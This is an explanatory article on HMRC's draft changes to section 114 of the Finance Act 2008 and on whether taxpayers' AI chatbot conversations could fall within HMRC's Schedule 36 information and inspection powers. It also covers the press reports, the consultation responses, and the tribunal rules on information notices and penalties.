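# HMRC's proposed information powers and taxpayers' AI chat records

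## What was proposed and what was reported

His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC) is the tax authority of the United Kingdom. To check whether someone has paid the right amount of tax, it can demand documents and information from that person and, within limits, from other people and companies. Most of its civil powers to do so are in Schedule 36 to the Finance Act 2008. Section 114 of the same Act lets HMRC inspect computers used in connection with documents that it may already demand. In July 2026 HMRC published draft clauses that would rewrite section 114 to suit cloud services and modern software. In November 2026 several newspapers reported that the new wording could cover what taxpayers type into AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. The draft does not mention AI or chatbots, so whether the newspapers were right depends on how its wording is interpreted.

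### How people report tax and how HMRC checks it

Most employees in the UK don't work out their own tax, because their employer deducts it from their pay. People with other income, typically sole traders and landlords, send HMRC a Self Assessment return after the tax year ends on 5 April. They declare their income, claim expenses and reliefs, and are responsible for the return's accuracy. Companies do much the same for corporation tax. HMRC initially accepts most returns without checking them and checks a minority later, so the system relies heavily on people to get their figures right and be able to explain them afterwards.

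This work increasingly runs through software. Since April 2026, sole traders and landlords with larger incomes have had to keep digital records and report through compatible programs, under a scheme called Making Tax Digital. The accountancy firm Dunkleys gives the threshold for the first group as £50,000 of combined gross income from self-employment and property in the 2024/25 return. Cattell (2026) points out in *HMRC gives guidance to software developers on the use of AI* that many other taxpayers and their advisers already file through commercial products. Her article concerns the expectations that HMRC set in February 2026 for generative AI in those products. AI can enter a tax return through a feature of the program that files it, or through a general chatbot that the taxpayer consults separately and that has no connection with HMRC. Much of the confusion in the November coverage comes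 from treating the two as the same.

A compliance check is HMRC's examination of whether a person has paid the right tax. It can cover anything from one expense claim to several years of a company's accounts. The officer usually asks for information informally first, by letter or telephone, and most checks need nothing stronger. If the taxpayer refuses or delays, the officer can send an information notice, a formal written demand with penalties for not complying. Under *Schedule 36 Information and inspection powers* (2022), the officer may use a notice to obtain information or documents "reasonably required" to check the person's tax position, or to collect a tax debt.

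HMRC's compliance checks have long covered electronic records. *CH218400*, a page of the manual for its compliance staff, lists computer systems that may hold useful data, from programmable tills and networked systems to tablets and some mobile phones. Officers are advised that paper copies of electronic records will usually be enough, so inspecting the machine itself is the exception. An officer who wanted to see a chat would very likely start by asking for a printout or an exported file.

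### What an AI chat record contains

An AI chat record contains the user's prompts and the AI system's answers. It may also keep copies of files the user uploaded. If the system works as an agent, carrying out steps by itself such as sorting bank transactions or filling in a spreadsheet, the record can include a log of those actions. It also holds data that users seldom look at, such as the time of each message and the version of the model that produced the answer.

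The amount of tax information people share with AI varies widely. In *4 ways AI can help with your tax return*, an article from the consumer organisation Which?, a taxpayer called Chris says he gives the AI extensive details of his finances, including his previous year's return, to see how pension contributions or charitable giving might reduce his bill. He also uploads his accountant's finished official assessment to ChatGPT to check it for errors. Robert, a 73-year-old former programmer, needed less help. He had to declare his own investment interest after a change of tax code, found HMRC's letters and online guidance unclear, and used AI to explain the deductions.

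Chris and Robert both have chat records about tax, but the records are very different. Chris's is close to a set of working papers. HMRC already has some of the information in it from last year's return, but not the alternatives he tried out or any mistake the chatbot found in the accountant's figures. Robert, by his own account, used the chatbot more like a guide or a helpline. A phrase like "HMRC could see your AI chats" covers both cases, but the argument for disclosure is much stronger in Chris's.

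A conversation with a chatbot can leave more than one record. The government's own chatbot, in the GOV.UK app, answers only from official guidance. Which? found that it saves a user's conversation history for 90 days but keeps logs for 12 months, for cybersecurity and product development. If both periods run from the day of the conversation, the operator keeps a log for about nine months after the user can no longer look up the exchange. The government also stores the data separately from the identities in One Login, its sign-in service, which should make it harder to connect a log with a named person. Commercial chatbots have their own retention rules, but their operators may also keep records that the customer can't see.

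Over 30% of businesses in a 2026 survey had put a tax question to a chatbot, which is the best available figure for how many people do this. The survey was run by the Administrative Burdens Advisory Board, an independent body that advises HMRC on the problems of small businesses. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) covered the results in *Survey reveals mixed views on MTD and HMRC performance* (2026). The board's report came out on 15 September, according to RecoupIQ's *2025 to 2026 HMRC "Tell ABAB" report published today* (2026).

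The figure comes from people who chose to respond. The Administrative Burdens Advisory Board (2025) describes the exercise as an annual online survey, and the notice in Business Wales' *Tell ABAB Survey 2026* (2026) invited small businesses and tax agents to fill it in by 29 April. People who volunteer for an online questionnaire about tax administration may well be readier than others to try a chatbot. According to Dunkleys, the previous year's survey drew 3,146 responses, 77% of them from businesses and the rest from agents, but a large sample does not correct for self-selection. The survey also largely leaves out private individuals like Chris and Robert, and people who ask a chatbot about tax do not necessarily use its answer in a return. The survey does support the more limited point that the practice is already ordinary among small businesses, so a power reaching these records, if there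 is one, would concern a great many people.

### From the first consultation to the Bill

HMRC's plan to modernise its access to computer records predates the argument about chatbots. Trendall reported in *HMRC proposes expansion of powers for collecting data* (2023) that HMRC opened a consultation in May 2023 on changes that would let it reach information and systems in the cloud. HMRC was concerned at that stage with where businesses kept their books, and it said the law it relied on, some of it from the 1980s, was out of date.

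Separately, in January 2026, Sarah Osmond, HMRC's audit and governance lead for large business, told a webinar that companies' use of AI was becoming a focus when HMRC assesses how they manage tax risk. According to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Use a Focus for Monitoring Tax Governance, HMRC Official Says* (2026), she suggested that companies consider policies to fill gaps in what they know about how members of their tax teams use AI. This was advice to large companies about internal controls, not a plan to collect anyone's conversations. But it shows that HMRC was already thinking about individual employees' use of AI tools six months before the draft appeared.

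The draft clauses came out on 13 July 2026, together with the rest of the draft legislation for that year's Finance Bill. *s114 and Sch 36 FA 2008 information powers Draft Legislation* has four clauses, and only one of them deals with computer records. In place of "any computer and any associated apparatus or material", section 114 would cover "anything" where the relevant information is to be found. The other three clauses would

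- extend to cryptoasset service providers a type of notice that HMRC can now send to financial institutions without a tribunal's approval;
- widen the details that HMRC can demand in order to identify a taxpayer, for instance to an email address;
- allow notices about a dead person's tax more than four years after the death, if the tribunal approves.

In *L Day 2026 EN Civil Tax Reforms* (2026), the note accompanying the draft, HMRC argued that relevant tax information now often passes through cloud services and software products, sometimes with third parties involved, and that there may be no single computer to inspect. The new section 114 is meant to cover web-based systems, software logic, metadata, transaction logs and servers, among other things. HMRC also wrote that the clause creates no "free-standing" power to obtain information, and that existing safeguards, including tribunal approval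 and rights of appeal under Schedule 36, continue to apply. AI is not among the listed examples, although several of them would describe an AI service.

A technical consultation on the draft ran until 7 September. The responses that ICAEW has listed show little sign that the accountancy profession was worried about chatbots at this point. ICAEW's *The Finance Bill*, a running record of the legislation, summarises the institute's submission of 2 September on the information powers. The two requests in that summary are for a narrower definition of cryptoasset service providers and for an explicit rule that a human being must authorise financial notices. Neither concerns section 114. In October the institute gave written evidence on the draft Bill to a House of Lords sub-committee, and its five topics did not include the information powers. This is weak evidence about what the clause means,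 since a summary can leave things out and specialists can miss things, but it suggests that tax specialists did not see the clause as chiefly a measure about AI.

The Chancellor presented the Budget on 28 October, and the Finance Bill 2026-27 was introduced in the House of Commons on 3 November. On the same day, HMRC made a minor update to its policy paper on the measure, *Reforming information powers and modernising computer records law*. Ingham (2026), in *HMRC to gain powers to inspect software behind tax calculations*, reports that the update revised the information about how many businesses the measure would affect.

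In early December 2026 the Bill was still before Parliament, where MPs can amend its clauses. Until the Bill receives Royal Assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law, an officer who wants to look at a taxpayer's computer has to rely on section 114 as it stands. HMRC's new powers of inspection should then start in 2027.

### What the November reports added

The press took up the measure within a week of the Bill's introduction, and later reports made broader claims about it. Ingham's article in the magazine Business Matters on 9 November was about software. She wrote that HMRC would be able to inspect how a tax figure was produced, including the automated systems used. Her main source was Qdos, a company that sells tax insurance. Its chief executive, Seb Maley, took the proposals as a sign that HMRC wants to know what number a system produces and "how it arrived at that number". He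 added that taxpayers remain responsible for their tax when they use automation.

Maley's reading fits HMRC's own note, which lists both software logic and audit logs. His firm does business with people who fear a tax investigation, and he went on to recommend "trusted, reputable experts". But he did not claim that HMRC would read private conversations. Ingham also reported Qdos's qualification that HMRC could examine the workings only where it already has a legal right to request the information.

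The Telegraph and the Independent ran the story on 11 November, shifting the subject from tax software to AI companies. IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat* (2026), published the next day, relays the Independent's report that HMRC could ask software providers and AI platforms for information showing how taxpayers reached their figures. Including AI platforms is a considerable step. It would be no surprise for a law about tax records to cover companies that make accounting software, since people use it to keep those records, but only a small part of the millions of conversations held by a general chatbot company are about tax.

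The IBTimes UK headline went further, referring to the handing over of taxpayers' chat records. The article stated that the draft does not explicitly refer to AI and does not give HMRC unrestricted access to chatbot conversations. The headline alone therefore gave a different impression of the law from the first paragraph.

Nimesh Shah, of the accountancy firm Blick Rothenberg, asked whether prompts, workings drafted by AI and the logs of AI agents could become disclosable. The answer may differ for each of these parts of a chat record. Workings that a taxpayer copied into a return are similar to the papers HMRC has always asked for. A prompt may record only a passing thought. An agent's log may be the only record of how a figure was reached, particularly if the taxpayer never did the calculation themselves.

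HMRC replied publicly that it needs an existing lawful basis to obtain such information. This agrees with its explanatory note from July and rules out the most alarming version of the story, in which the new section 114 would by itself give the tax authority access to people's chat histories. The reply does not answer Shah's point, because Schedule 36 is an existing lawful basis and already covers any document or information that an officer reasonably requires for a check. If a chat about a disputed expense claim meets that test, HMRC can demand it from the taxpayer without the new clause.

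## What the draft changes in section 114

HMRC's power to demand chat records from a taxpayer is in paragraph 1 of Schedule 36, which the draft clauses do not change. The November reports stem from a proposed change to section 114, which supports Schedule 36 by defining "document" for tax law generally and allowing specialists to examine computers used in connection with documents. The draft would widen both the definition and the examination power, and would also require software developers to help with an examination.

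### The section as it stands

Section 114 of the *Finance Act 2008* defines "document" as "anything in which information of any description is recorded" for every law that requires someone to produce documents to HMRC or let HMRC inspect them. The effect is clearest in Schedule 36. Under *Information and inspection powers* (2022), an officer may require a person "to provide information" or "to produce a document". Providing information means answering a question, if necessary by writing something new, while producing a document means handing over something that already exists. Under section 114, that can be a spreadsheet, a voice message or a memory stick as well as paper. The definition also applies to the rules on penalties and offences, so a trader who doctored a spreadsheet before sending it in could not argue that a computer file is not a document.

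Under subsection (3), an "authorised person" may at any reasonable time get access to a computer, inspect it and check how it works. The computer must be one that someone uses, or has used, in connection with a document that a person "has been, or may be, required" to produce to HMRC. On that wording, HMRC need not have sent an information notice before the inspection, as long as it could lawfully send one.

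The person who uses the computer, and anyone in charge of it or concerned with its operation, must give reasonable help. Anyone who obstructs the inspection, or does not give that help within a reasonable time, is liable to a £300 penalty, which they can appeal against. The section provides for no further penalty if the refusal continues.

Few officers are allowed to use this power themselves. According to *How to do a compliance check*, HMRC's manual for compliance staff, the authorised persons are specialists with training in computer systems, such as members of the Digital Forensic Group. Any other officer has to call one in and must not try to get into the computer alone. The Commissioners who run HMRC can also authorise an outsider, so if HMRC wanted to examine an AI system, it could presumably hire someone who understands such systems.

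### The new wording

The July draft, *Draft Finance Bill Measures*, keeps the structure of the section and replaces the words that tie it to computers.

| Subject | Present section 114 | July draft |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Computer records etc" | "Digital information" |
| Meaning of "document" in other tax laws | Anything "in which information of any description is recorded" | Anything "where information of any description is to be found" |
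| What an authorised person may inspect | "any computer and any associated apparatus or material" | "anything" |
| What its use must be connected with | A relevant document | A relevant document, relevant information or a relevant thing |
| Who must help | Users of the computer, and people in charge of it or concerned with its operation | The same people, and anyone who "created, developed or produced" the thing |
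| Penalty for obstruction or for not helping | £300 | £300 |

A "relevant document" is still one that a person has had to produce, or may have to produce, under another law. The draft adds a "relevant thing", which is anything containing information that a person may have to produce in the same way. "Relevant information" is any information that is, or may be, in a relevant document or a relevant thing. If a landlord's rent figures are in an online bookkeeping account, the account is a relevant thing, and everything else in it is also relevant information.

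The draft doesn't change the definition of a copy. A document could in future be anything in which information is found, whether or not anyone recorded it there, but a copy would still be something onto which information "recorded in the document" has been copied. The mismatch probably matters little in practice, but it suggests that the drafters amended an old section piecemeal and didn't carry the change from "recorded" through to this definition.

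The wording above is from the July draft. Parliament will vote on the clause in the Bill introduced on 3 November, which may have changed after consultation, so anyone applying the section to a real case should start from the Bill. Ingham described the same reform six days after the Bill was introduced.

The tax software company Recap (2026), which responded to the consultation, expects the measure to take effect in spring 2027, when the Bill should receive Royal Assent. Older chats may still be covered, because the section applies to things that someone "is or has been" using, and the draft clause has no exception for records made before it becomes law.

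The other three clauses amend Schedule 36 instead. They cover cryptoasset businesses, identifying details and the tax of people who have died. They would also end HMRC's duty to report to Parliament each year on its financial institution notices. The tribunal would hold a hearing to decide on late notices about people who have died, and neither the taxpayer's side nor the recipient would attend.

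### A supporting power

In the explanatory note to the draft, *Clause 1*, HMRC describes section 114 as a supporting provision and denies that the clause creates a free-standing information power, meaning one that an officer can use by itself. Under paragraph 1 of Schedule 36, for example, an officer can send a notice that the taxpayer has to comply with or appeal. A supporting power works only alongside another power. Section 114 does not oblige anyone to hand over a document, so an officer could not use it alone to demand a chat from a taxpayer, either now or after the change. HMRC also tells its own staff that, under the present law, the section by itself confers no power to inspect, copy or remove documents.

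HMRC is right to call this a supporting power, but it can still matter a good deal. Section 114 defines "document" for other laws, so a wider definition increases what HMRC can demand under those laws. Once a document is anything where information is to be found, an officer using paragraph 1 of Schedule 36 could make the taxpayer produce anything of that kind that the officer reasonably requires for the check. Paragraph 1 would cover more than it does today, although its wording would not change. The same would happen for every other tax HMRC administers, because section 114 applies to them all.

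The inspection in subsection (3) is also a separate power, in that people who obstruct it face a penalty. It depends on Schedule 36 or a similar law only for its subject matter. The inspection must concern something connected with a document or information that HMRC could lawfully require.

### The argument that chats are covered

The draft does not mention AI, but it doesn't mention the cloud or accounting software either, so the omission counts for little. Suppose that a sole trader has claimed the full cost of a van as a business expense, and HMRC suspects that her family uses it too. The argument for including her chats has three steps:

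1. Under Schedule 36, HMRC may require her to provide information about how she and her family use the van.
2. Some of that information is in a conversation with a chatbot, because she described the van's use there and asked how much of the cost she could claim.
3. Anything where such information is to be found is a relevant thing, so the conversation is a relevant thing, and so is the account or system that holds it.

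It follows that an authorised person may inspect anything that she or others have used in connection with the conversation.

There is little to dispute in the last step. "Anything" is a very broad word, and HMRC's examples in the explanatory note, which include databases and interfaces, fit a chatbot well. A lawyer might use the new heading, "Digital information", to argue that "anything" means only digital things, but that wouldn't help the trader, whose chat is digital.

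Whether a chat meets the step about its contents depends on the facts. Chris, the taxpayer who gave the AI his previous year's return, very likely has information in his chats that HMRC could require. If Robert's questions about his deductions contained no figures, his conversation would be mostly general information about tax rules, which HMRC hardly needs to get from him. The draft therefore neither includes nor excludes AI chats as a class, and whether a particular chat qualifies depends on what is in it.

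Most disputes would be about the first step, because an officer has to show that the information is reasonably required. The draft does not change that test, which is in Schedule 36.

The trader could also raise a technical objection. The draft defines a relevant thing by the information that a person may have to "produce", whereas under Schedule 36 people produce documents and "provide" information. Section 114 says that "produce" includes equivalent expressions such as "furnish" and "deliver", but only for documents. On a very strict reading, a fact that HMRC can obtain only by asking a question would not make anything a relevant thing. A tribunal would probably reject this argument, since the whole purpose of the amendment is to bring in information that is not in documents, but adding "provide" to the definition would have ruled it out.

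Even if every step holds, the conclusion is narrower than the IBTimes UK headline about handing over chat records. Section 114 would let a specialist access and inspect the system and check how it works, but HMRC would still need an information notice under Schedule 36 to make someone hand over the conversation. The newspapers were right that the new wording can cover a chat, but it can also cover almost any other digital record with tax information in it.

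### What present law already covers

The new definition of "document" makes almost no difference for an ordinary saved chat, which already counts as a document under the law in force since 2008 because information is recorded in it. So do an exported file, a screenshot, and the log on the AI company's server. An authorised person may already inspect the phone or laptop the trader typed on, because it is a computer she used in connection with the document. The AI company's servers arguably qualify too, and the company has charge of them.

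The new wording matters more for systems than for transcripts. In its note, HMRC points to the lack of a single computer to inspect and says the information needed to understand a tax record "may not exist as a separate document". For example, an online bookkeeping service might treat 60% of every phone bill as a business cost. The return shows only the resulting total, while the 60% rule is in the supplier's code, perhaps running on several machines that also serve thousands of other customers. HMRC can already check the operation of "any computer", but the supplier could dispute which computer that is and whether a rule in a shared service counts as "associated apparatus or material". If the section covers "anything", the supplier could no longer raise either objection.

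The change from "recorded" to "to be found" helps HMRC obtain information that a system produces only on request. For example, a bookkeeping program may record the figures behind a profit forecast but recalculate the forecast each time it is displayed, without ever saving it. HMRC says in the note that it wants the section to apply to information "generated, processed or held through software", and "recorded" comfortably covers only information that is held. AI systems generate a great deal on request, so this change could matter more for them than for older programs.

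The clearest addition is the developers' duty to help. According to HMRC's guidance, section 114 does not currently apply when officers deal with computer manufacturers or software houses as third parties, and any help from such companies is voluntary. The law firm Simmons & Simmons writes in *Taxation of cryptoassets* (2026) that one reason for the reform is that HMRC considers the present definition stops it from obtaining information about software from third parties and intermediaries. The draft would require anyone who "created, developed or produced" the thing under inspection to give reasonable assistance or face the £300 penalty.

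HMRC writes in the note that the clause "clarifies" how section 114 applies to modern systems. That is a fair description for cloud storage but not for developers, because the clause would give them a duty that, according to HMRC's guidance, they do not have now. Trendall reported from the 2023 consultation that the older aim of the law was to give HMRC the same access to computer records as to paper ones. The new duty does not follow from that aim, since making a paper ledger did not oblige the manufacturer to help a tax inspector.

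The new duty may add less than it seems to for a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer also operates the system, and people concerned with a computer's operation must already help. The difference is greater for software that the taxpayer runs without the maker's involvement, such as an AI model a business has downloaded onto its own machines. Today the maker of that model could decline to help. After the change, it would have a legal duty to assist, at least on paper, if the business had used the model for its tax records.

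The clause is also wider than HMRC's account of it. HMRC's note gives the example of help from a person "with relevant practical knowledge" of the system, but the clause covers "any person" who created, developed or produced the system, whether or not they have such knowledge. Read literally, that could include a programmer who left the company years ago or a volunteer who contributed to a free program. The word "reasonable" should protect most of them, since it is seldom reasonable to ask for help from someone who no longer knows the system.

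### Unrelated conversations in the same account

The definition of "relevant information" is the weakest drafting in the clause. In the July draft, it covers anything that a relevant document or relevant thing contains or might contain, even if it has nothing to do with tax.

The clause does not specify how large a "thing" is. Suppose the trader with the van has 300 conversations in her chatbot account, one about the van and the others about her daughter's illness, a quarrel with a neighbour, a job application and so on. If the relevant thing is the single conversation about the van, the definition does little harm. If it is the whole account, all 300 conversations are relevant information. An authorised person could then inspect anything used in connection with any of them, which might include a phone on which she had only ever discussed her daughter. The relevant thing could also be the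 chatbot company's entire database, in which case other customers' conversations would be relevant information too.

HMRC would presumably point to the note's statement that existing safeguards continue to apply, including statutory confidentiality, "reasonable requirements", tribunal approval, and any rights of appeal under Schedule 36. These protections are real, but most of them apply when HMRC demands information, not when it inspects a system. An officer must reasonably require a document before issuing a notice for it, the tribunal approves certain notices, and taxpayers appeal against notices. Confidentiality limits what HMRC may do with the daughter's medical history after a specialist has seen it, but does not stop the specialist from seeing it.

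Section 114 itself sets few limits on an inspection. The inspector must be authorised, the time must be reasonable, and there must be a connection with something relevant. The section provides for appeals only against the £300 penalty. A trader who thought an inspection went too far might have to refuse it, wait for the penalty and appeal against that.

The draft adds an express definition under which unrelated material is "relevant". Under the present law, a whole laptop can already count as a document because information is recorded in it, and HMRC's guidance treats it as one. The guidance says officers may take away a computer during an authorised inspection "in the same way as any other document". They must be able to show that removing it is proportionate, do so only in the most serious cases, and keep it only for as long as a specialist strictly needs to copy the relevant material.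 These limits already depend more on guidance than on the words of section 114.

HMRC has a reason to want a broad definition. Inspectors checking how a system reached a figure also need related information, such as the time of the calculation or the software version, and cannot always list it beforehand. They might be unable to carry out the check if they could look only at information that HMRC had already identified and could demand. But the definition could meet that need without including the daughter's illness if it covered only the information that HMRC may require and any other information needed to find or understand it.

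A tribunal would probably read a similar limit into the clause anyway. Judges are reluctant to interpret a tax statute as letting officials read medical conversations to answer a question about a van, and they can consult an explanatory note on a provision's purpose. But the note has no legal force, so a taxpayer would be in a stronger position if the limit were in the Act.

### Four kinds of AI record

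The transcript of the trader's conversation about the van is still saved in her account. It is already a document and would remain one after the change, so HMRC can ask her for it under Schedule 36 if it reasonably requires it. The new section 114 would affect only what other data a specialist could examine around the transcript, such as account metadata that might show when she asked the question or whether she asked it again in different words. Much of that data is recorded somewhere and is probably within the present law too.

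Many chatbots offer a temporary mode that removes a conversation from the user's history when it ends. If the company keeps a log for some time afterwards, as the operator of the GOV.UK chatbot does after a user's history expires, that log is a document the company holds. If nothing remains anywhere, there is no information "to be found" and the conversation cannot be a relevant thing. The draft does not oblige anyone to keep records or reconstruct a lost conversation. The words "may be" in the definition of relevant information might justify inspecting a system to see whether anything had survived, but only if that system is connected with something else that HMRC can require. An officer could also ask the trader what she told the chatbot. She would have to answer from memory, but this would be a demand for information under Schedule 36, and section 114 would not apply.

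Suppose a shopkeeper has an AI agent read a year of bank transactions, sort them into categories and enter the totals in a spreadsheet, which is then used to prepare the return. The spreadsheet is a document, and so is the agent's log if there is one. But the log may show only that the agent put a £900 payment under "repairs", and not why. The new wording adds the most in this situation, which HMRC describes in the note, where no separate document explains how a record came about. The agent is plainly a thing the shopkeeper used in connection with the spreadsheet. A specialist could inspect it and check its operation, perhaps by giving it similar transactions to sort, without first establishing which computer it ran on. The company that developed the agent would have to give reasonable help. The present section already requires help from the shopkeeper and whoever operates the agent, but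 not from a developer who only supplied the software.

On the draft's wording, an authorised person could ask for access to the AI model itself and check its operation. Under subsection (3) it is enough that somebody used the model in connection with a relevant document, and the agent used it to fill in the spreadsheet. The model does not have to be a relevant thing, and it is unlikely to be one. A language model is a very large set of numbers that its developer fixed through training before the shopkeeper used it. It contains information in some sense, but not normally the shopkeeper's bank transactions, which the model receives as input and which are stored, if at all, in separate records. It is less certain that HMRC could access and check the model today, since it would have to argue that a model is "material" associated with a computer.

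A developer would probably resist a request for access to the model much more strongly than a request for one customer's log, because the model serves all its other customers and its inner workings are valuable trade secrets. The clause does not specifically protect trade secrets, so the developer would have to argue that the assistance requested was unreasonable. The only sanction in section 114 is the £300 penalty, which is negligible for a large AI company.

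### Responses to the consultation

Tax advisers paid much more attention to the cryptoasset clause than to section 114. ICAEW (2026), in an article on its responses to the draft Finance Bill, covered the new definitions of computer records under a heading about changes to cryptoasset taxation, where it also repeated its request for a narrower definition of cryptoasset service providers. KPMG (2026) listed the measure among less significant announcements and expected it to interest mainly the financial sector. Simmons & Simmons explained section 114 more fully, but in a briefing for cryptoasset businesses. It warned affected businesses to think carefully about how their systems would need updating, and did not comment on the breadth of "anything" or "relevant information".

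The clause was in the same package as a measure with obvious, well-organised opponents, and most of the specialists who read the package did so on those opponents' behalf. This may explain why the possible effect on chatbots came as news in November.

Recap was an exception, at least on the developers' duty. The company makes software that calculates tax on cryptoassets, and its response of 7 September objected that the duty has no express protection for proprietary code, no limit on the amount of work and no provision for costs. It asked the government to add several conditions:

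- HMRC should seek voluntary cooperation first, and then make a written request tied to an identified enquiry.
- A developer should not have to disclose source code where an explanation would do.
- There should be a route to the tribunal before the work begins, and HMRC should pay the costs.
- HMRC should not be able to make a developer weaken its encryption or build a new way into its system.

Recap has a commercial interest in the matter. It encrypts customers' portfolios so that it cannot read them, and its public account of the response presents the proposals as a reason to choose its product. Its complaint that there is no limit on the work is also too strong. The draft keeps the word "reasonable", and HMRC's present guidance says that a request for assistance should be proportionate and should not impose an undue burden. The guidance on costs is less reassuring for developers. It says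 that a business may object to the expense of helping, but that HMRC's right to request information is the same whether the business runs its own computers or pays an outside agency to do it. That is a reasonable answer to a taxpayer who chose the arrangement, but it is harder to justify to a software developer with no tax dispute of its own. Recap's request for an order of steps and for payment is strongest in the developer's case.

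Another of Recap's arguments is weaker when applied to AI companies. Recap told HMRC that everything a tax software provider holds about a customer comes from records that the customer and the cryptoasset exchanges already have, so a notice to the provider yields nothing new. A chatbot company may hold the only copy of a conversation that the user has deleted, or a log that the user could never see. HMRC would therefore have more to gain from approaching a chatbot company, with more at stake for the user.

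Recap also criticised the government's assessment of the measure's impact, which put the number of affected businesses "in the 100s" and the administrative burden at "negligible". HMRC revised the information on business numbers in November. A figure in the hundreds might be right if HMRC expects to use the power rarely, but far more businesses than that have created, developed or produced something a taxpayer uses for tax records. In its public reply to the press that month, HMRC said it needs an existing lawful basis to obtain information, but did not address the developers' duty or the definition of relevant information.

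## When HMRC can demand a chat from the taxpayer

HMRC would use a taxpayer notice to get a chat from the person who had it. This is an information notice addressed to the person whose tax HMRC is checking. Officers have been able to send these notices under paragraph 1 of Schedule 36 since April 2009, and a saved chat already counts as a document they can ask for. Whether the taxpayer must hand it over depends mainly on whether the officer reasonably requires it. If the chat is also a statutory record, meaning one that tax law requires the taxpayer to keep, the taxpayer cannot appeal against the demand.

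### How a taxpayer notice works

HMRC usually starts with an informal request. At this stage, an officer may ask for more than a notice could compel, provided the request is a reasonable and proportionate response to a risk, but HMRC tells its staff never to imply that they could enforce it. A taxpayer who is informally asked for her full chatbot history is free to refuse or to send only part of it. The informal stage can last for months if the taxpayer cooperates, according to a guide to these notices by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Officers rarely skip this stage, but they might if, for example, they worry that someone will delete relevant information such as a chat, which takes seconds to delete.

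The notice must be in writing. Under *Finance Act 2008, Schedule 36* (2008), any officer can give one without a judge's permission, although the officer may ask the tribunal to approve it first. The tribunal may approve the notice only if it is satisfied that the officer is justified in giving it. HMRC must also have told the taxpayer what it wants and given the tribunal a summary of her objections, unless the tribunal accepts that warning her might put the tax at risk. If the tribunal approves the notice, she cannot appeal against it. Pinsent Masons says HMRC usually seeks approval for taxpayer notices only in exceptional circumstances.

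According to HMRC's *CH23220*, a page of its Compliance Handbook, the officer may specify the document or just describe it, and should allow a reasonable time to produce it, normally about 30 days. Since a description is enough, the officer need not know that a chat exists. A demand for "any record showing how you calculated the gain" would cover a chat, a spreadsheet or handwritten notes.

Officers have less control over the format. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Couldwell Concrete Flooring Ltd v Revenue & Customs* (2015), HMRC accepted that it could not make the company supply its sales records on a disc or memory stick, and the tribunal agreed that HMRC must take documents in the form in which they exist. A taxpayer could presumably send an ordinary export or printout of a chat without turning it into a table for the officer. The officer could still ask her questions.

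Once someone has filed a return, paragraph 21 restricts taxpayer notices for that year. The officer usually needs either an open enquiry into the return, which HMRC must normally begin within twelve months of receiving it, or a reason to suspect that the person has paid too little tax. In *David Hackmey v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2022), the First-tier Tribunal described reason to suspect as a "low bar" but said it requires evidence. *Dealing with HMRC information notices* (Craggs and Williams, 2024) describes a case in which HMRC failed to meet this test. A couple named Hegarty had given land to their son, and it then sold for four times the value in their capital gains calculations. HMRC lost after relying on the documents alone and not calling the officer as a witness.

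An HMRC officer needs an authorised officer's agreement to demand a document that originated more than six years before the notice, according to the law firm RPC's guide *How to respond to an information request* (2025). This limit will not apply to any ChatGPT conversation until late 2028, because the service opened to the public in November 2022.

A taxpayer who objects has 30 days to appeal to HMRC in writing, with her reasons, and the dispute can then go to the tribunal. If she appeals against the whole notice, she does not have to comply with any of it until the appeal ends. If she objects only to the chat, she must still supply everything else on the list, according to HMRC's *CH24320*. An appeal can take years. Hackmey's notice was dated September 2018, and the tribunal decided his appeal in May 2022.

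The tribunal can confirm, vary or set aside the notice. Its decision can't be appealed to the Upper Tribunal, as tax decisions normally can, and can only be challenged by judicial review, in which the High Court considers whether the decision was lawful. Few rulings from higher courts therefore exist to settle differences between First-tier judges, who do not bind each other and have read "statutory records" both widely and narrowly.

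### Penalties for not complying

The £300 and £3,000 penalties reported in the press are for different failures. Neither applies to using a chatbot or putting the wrong figure in a tax return.

| What the taxpayer does | Penalty under Schedule 36 |
|---|---|
| Fails to comply with the notice | £300 |
| Still fails to comply after that penalty | Up to £60 a day |
| Still fails to comply, and HMRC believes she has paid significantly less tax as a result | An additional sum, which the Upper Tribunal decides |
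| Gives inaccurate information, or produces an inaccurate document, in response to the notice | Up to £3,000 for each inaccuracy |

The last penalty applies only if the inaccuracy is careless or deliberate, or if the taxpayer knows of it at the time or learns of it later and does not tell HMRC.

Someone who held back a chat for 90 days after the £300 penalty could owe up to £5,400 more in daily penalties. HMRC does not always charge the maximum. In the First-tier Tribunal case *Qubic Tax Ltd v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2020), it had set the rate at £25 a day, partly because the company had supplied some of what HMRC wanted. A person with a reasonable excuse for not complying owes no penalty.

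Anyone who thinks a notice is invalid should appeal against it. RPC warns that, since a Court of Appeal decision in 2018, a taxpayer penalised for ignoring a notice cannot escape the penalty by arguing that the notice was invalid.

HMRC's *CH271100* explains that the £3,000 penalty can apply to someone who hands over a document containing an inaccuracy and does not tell HMRC about it. Chat transcripts can contain plenty of mistakes by both the chatbot and the user, so a taxpayer who has noticed one that matters should point it out when she sends the transcript. She also risks the penalty if she sends chatbot-written answers to the notice without checking them, because carelessness is enough to incur it.

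### What HMRC can reasonably require

Schedule 36 does not define "reasonably required". In *Apsley Way Property Holdings Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2023), the First-tier Tribunal split the phrase into two questions: whether the document would help HMRC to check the person's tax position, and whether it is objectively reasonable to demand it. A demand can fail on the second question because it is too broad, too onerous or disproportionate.

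HMRC's *CH21620* sets a similar test for its officers. They must be able to show why the information may help them decide the correct tax, and must weigh its importance against the burden of providing it. They do not have to show that it will change the tax, so an officer could properly demand a chat that turned out to be useless.

According to RPC, the statutory definition of "tax position" includes penalties as well as the amount of tax, and this may be HMRC's best argument for wanting chats. An officer can usually check a figure from invoices and bank statements without seeing the chats. But the penalty for a wrong figure depends partly on how careful the taxpayer was, and invoices are poor evidence of that, while a chat might be better.

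In Apsley Way, the First-tier Tribunal assumed that HMRC bears the burden of proof, as several earlier judges had done, but noted that no binding authority settles the point. *Schedule 36 Finance Act 2008*, a guide from the barristers' chambers 11KBW, says that HMRC should explain why an item is reasonably required and support the explanation with evidence, because merely asserting it is not enough.

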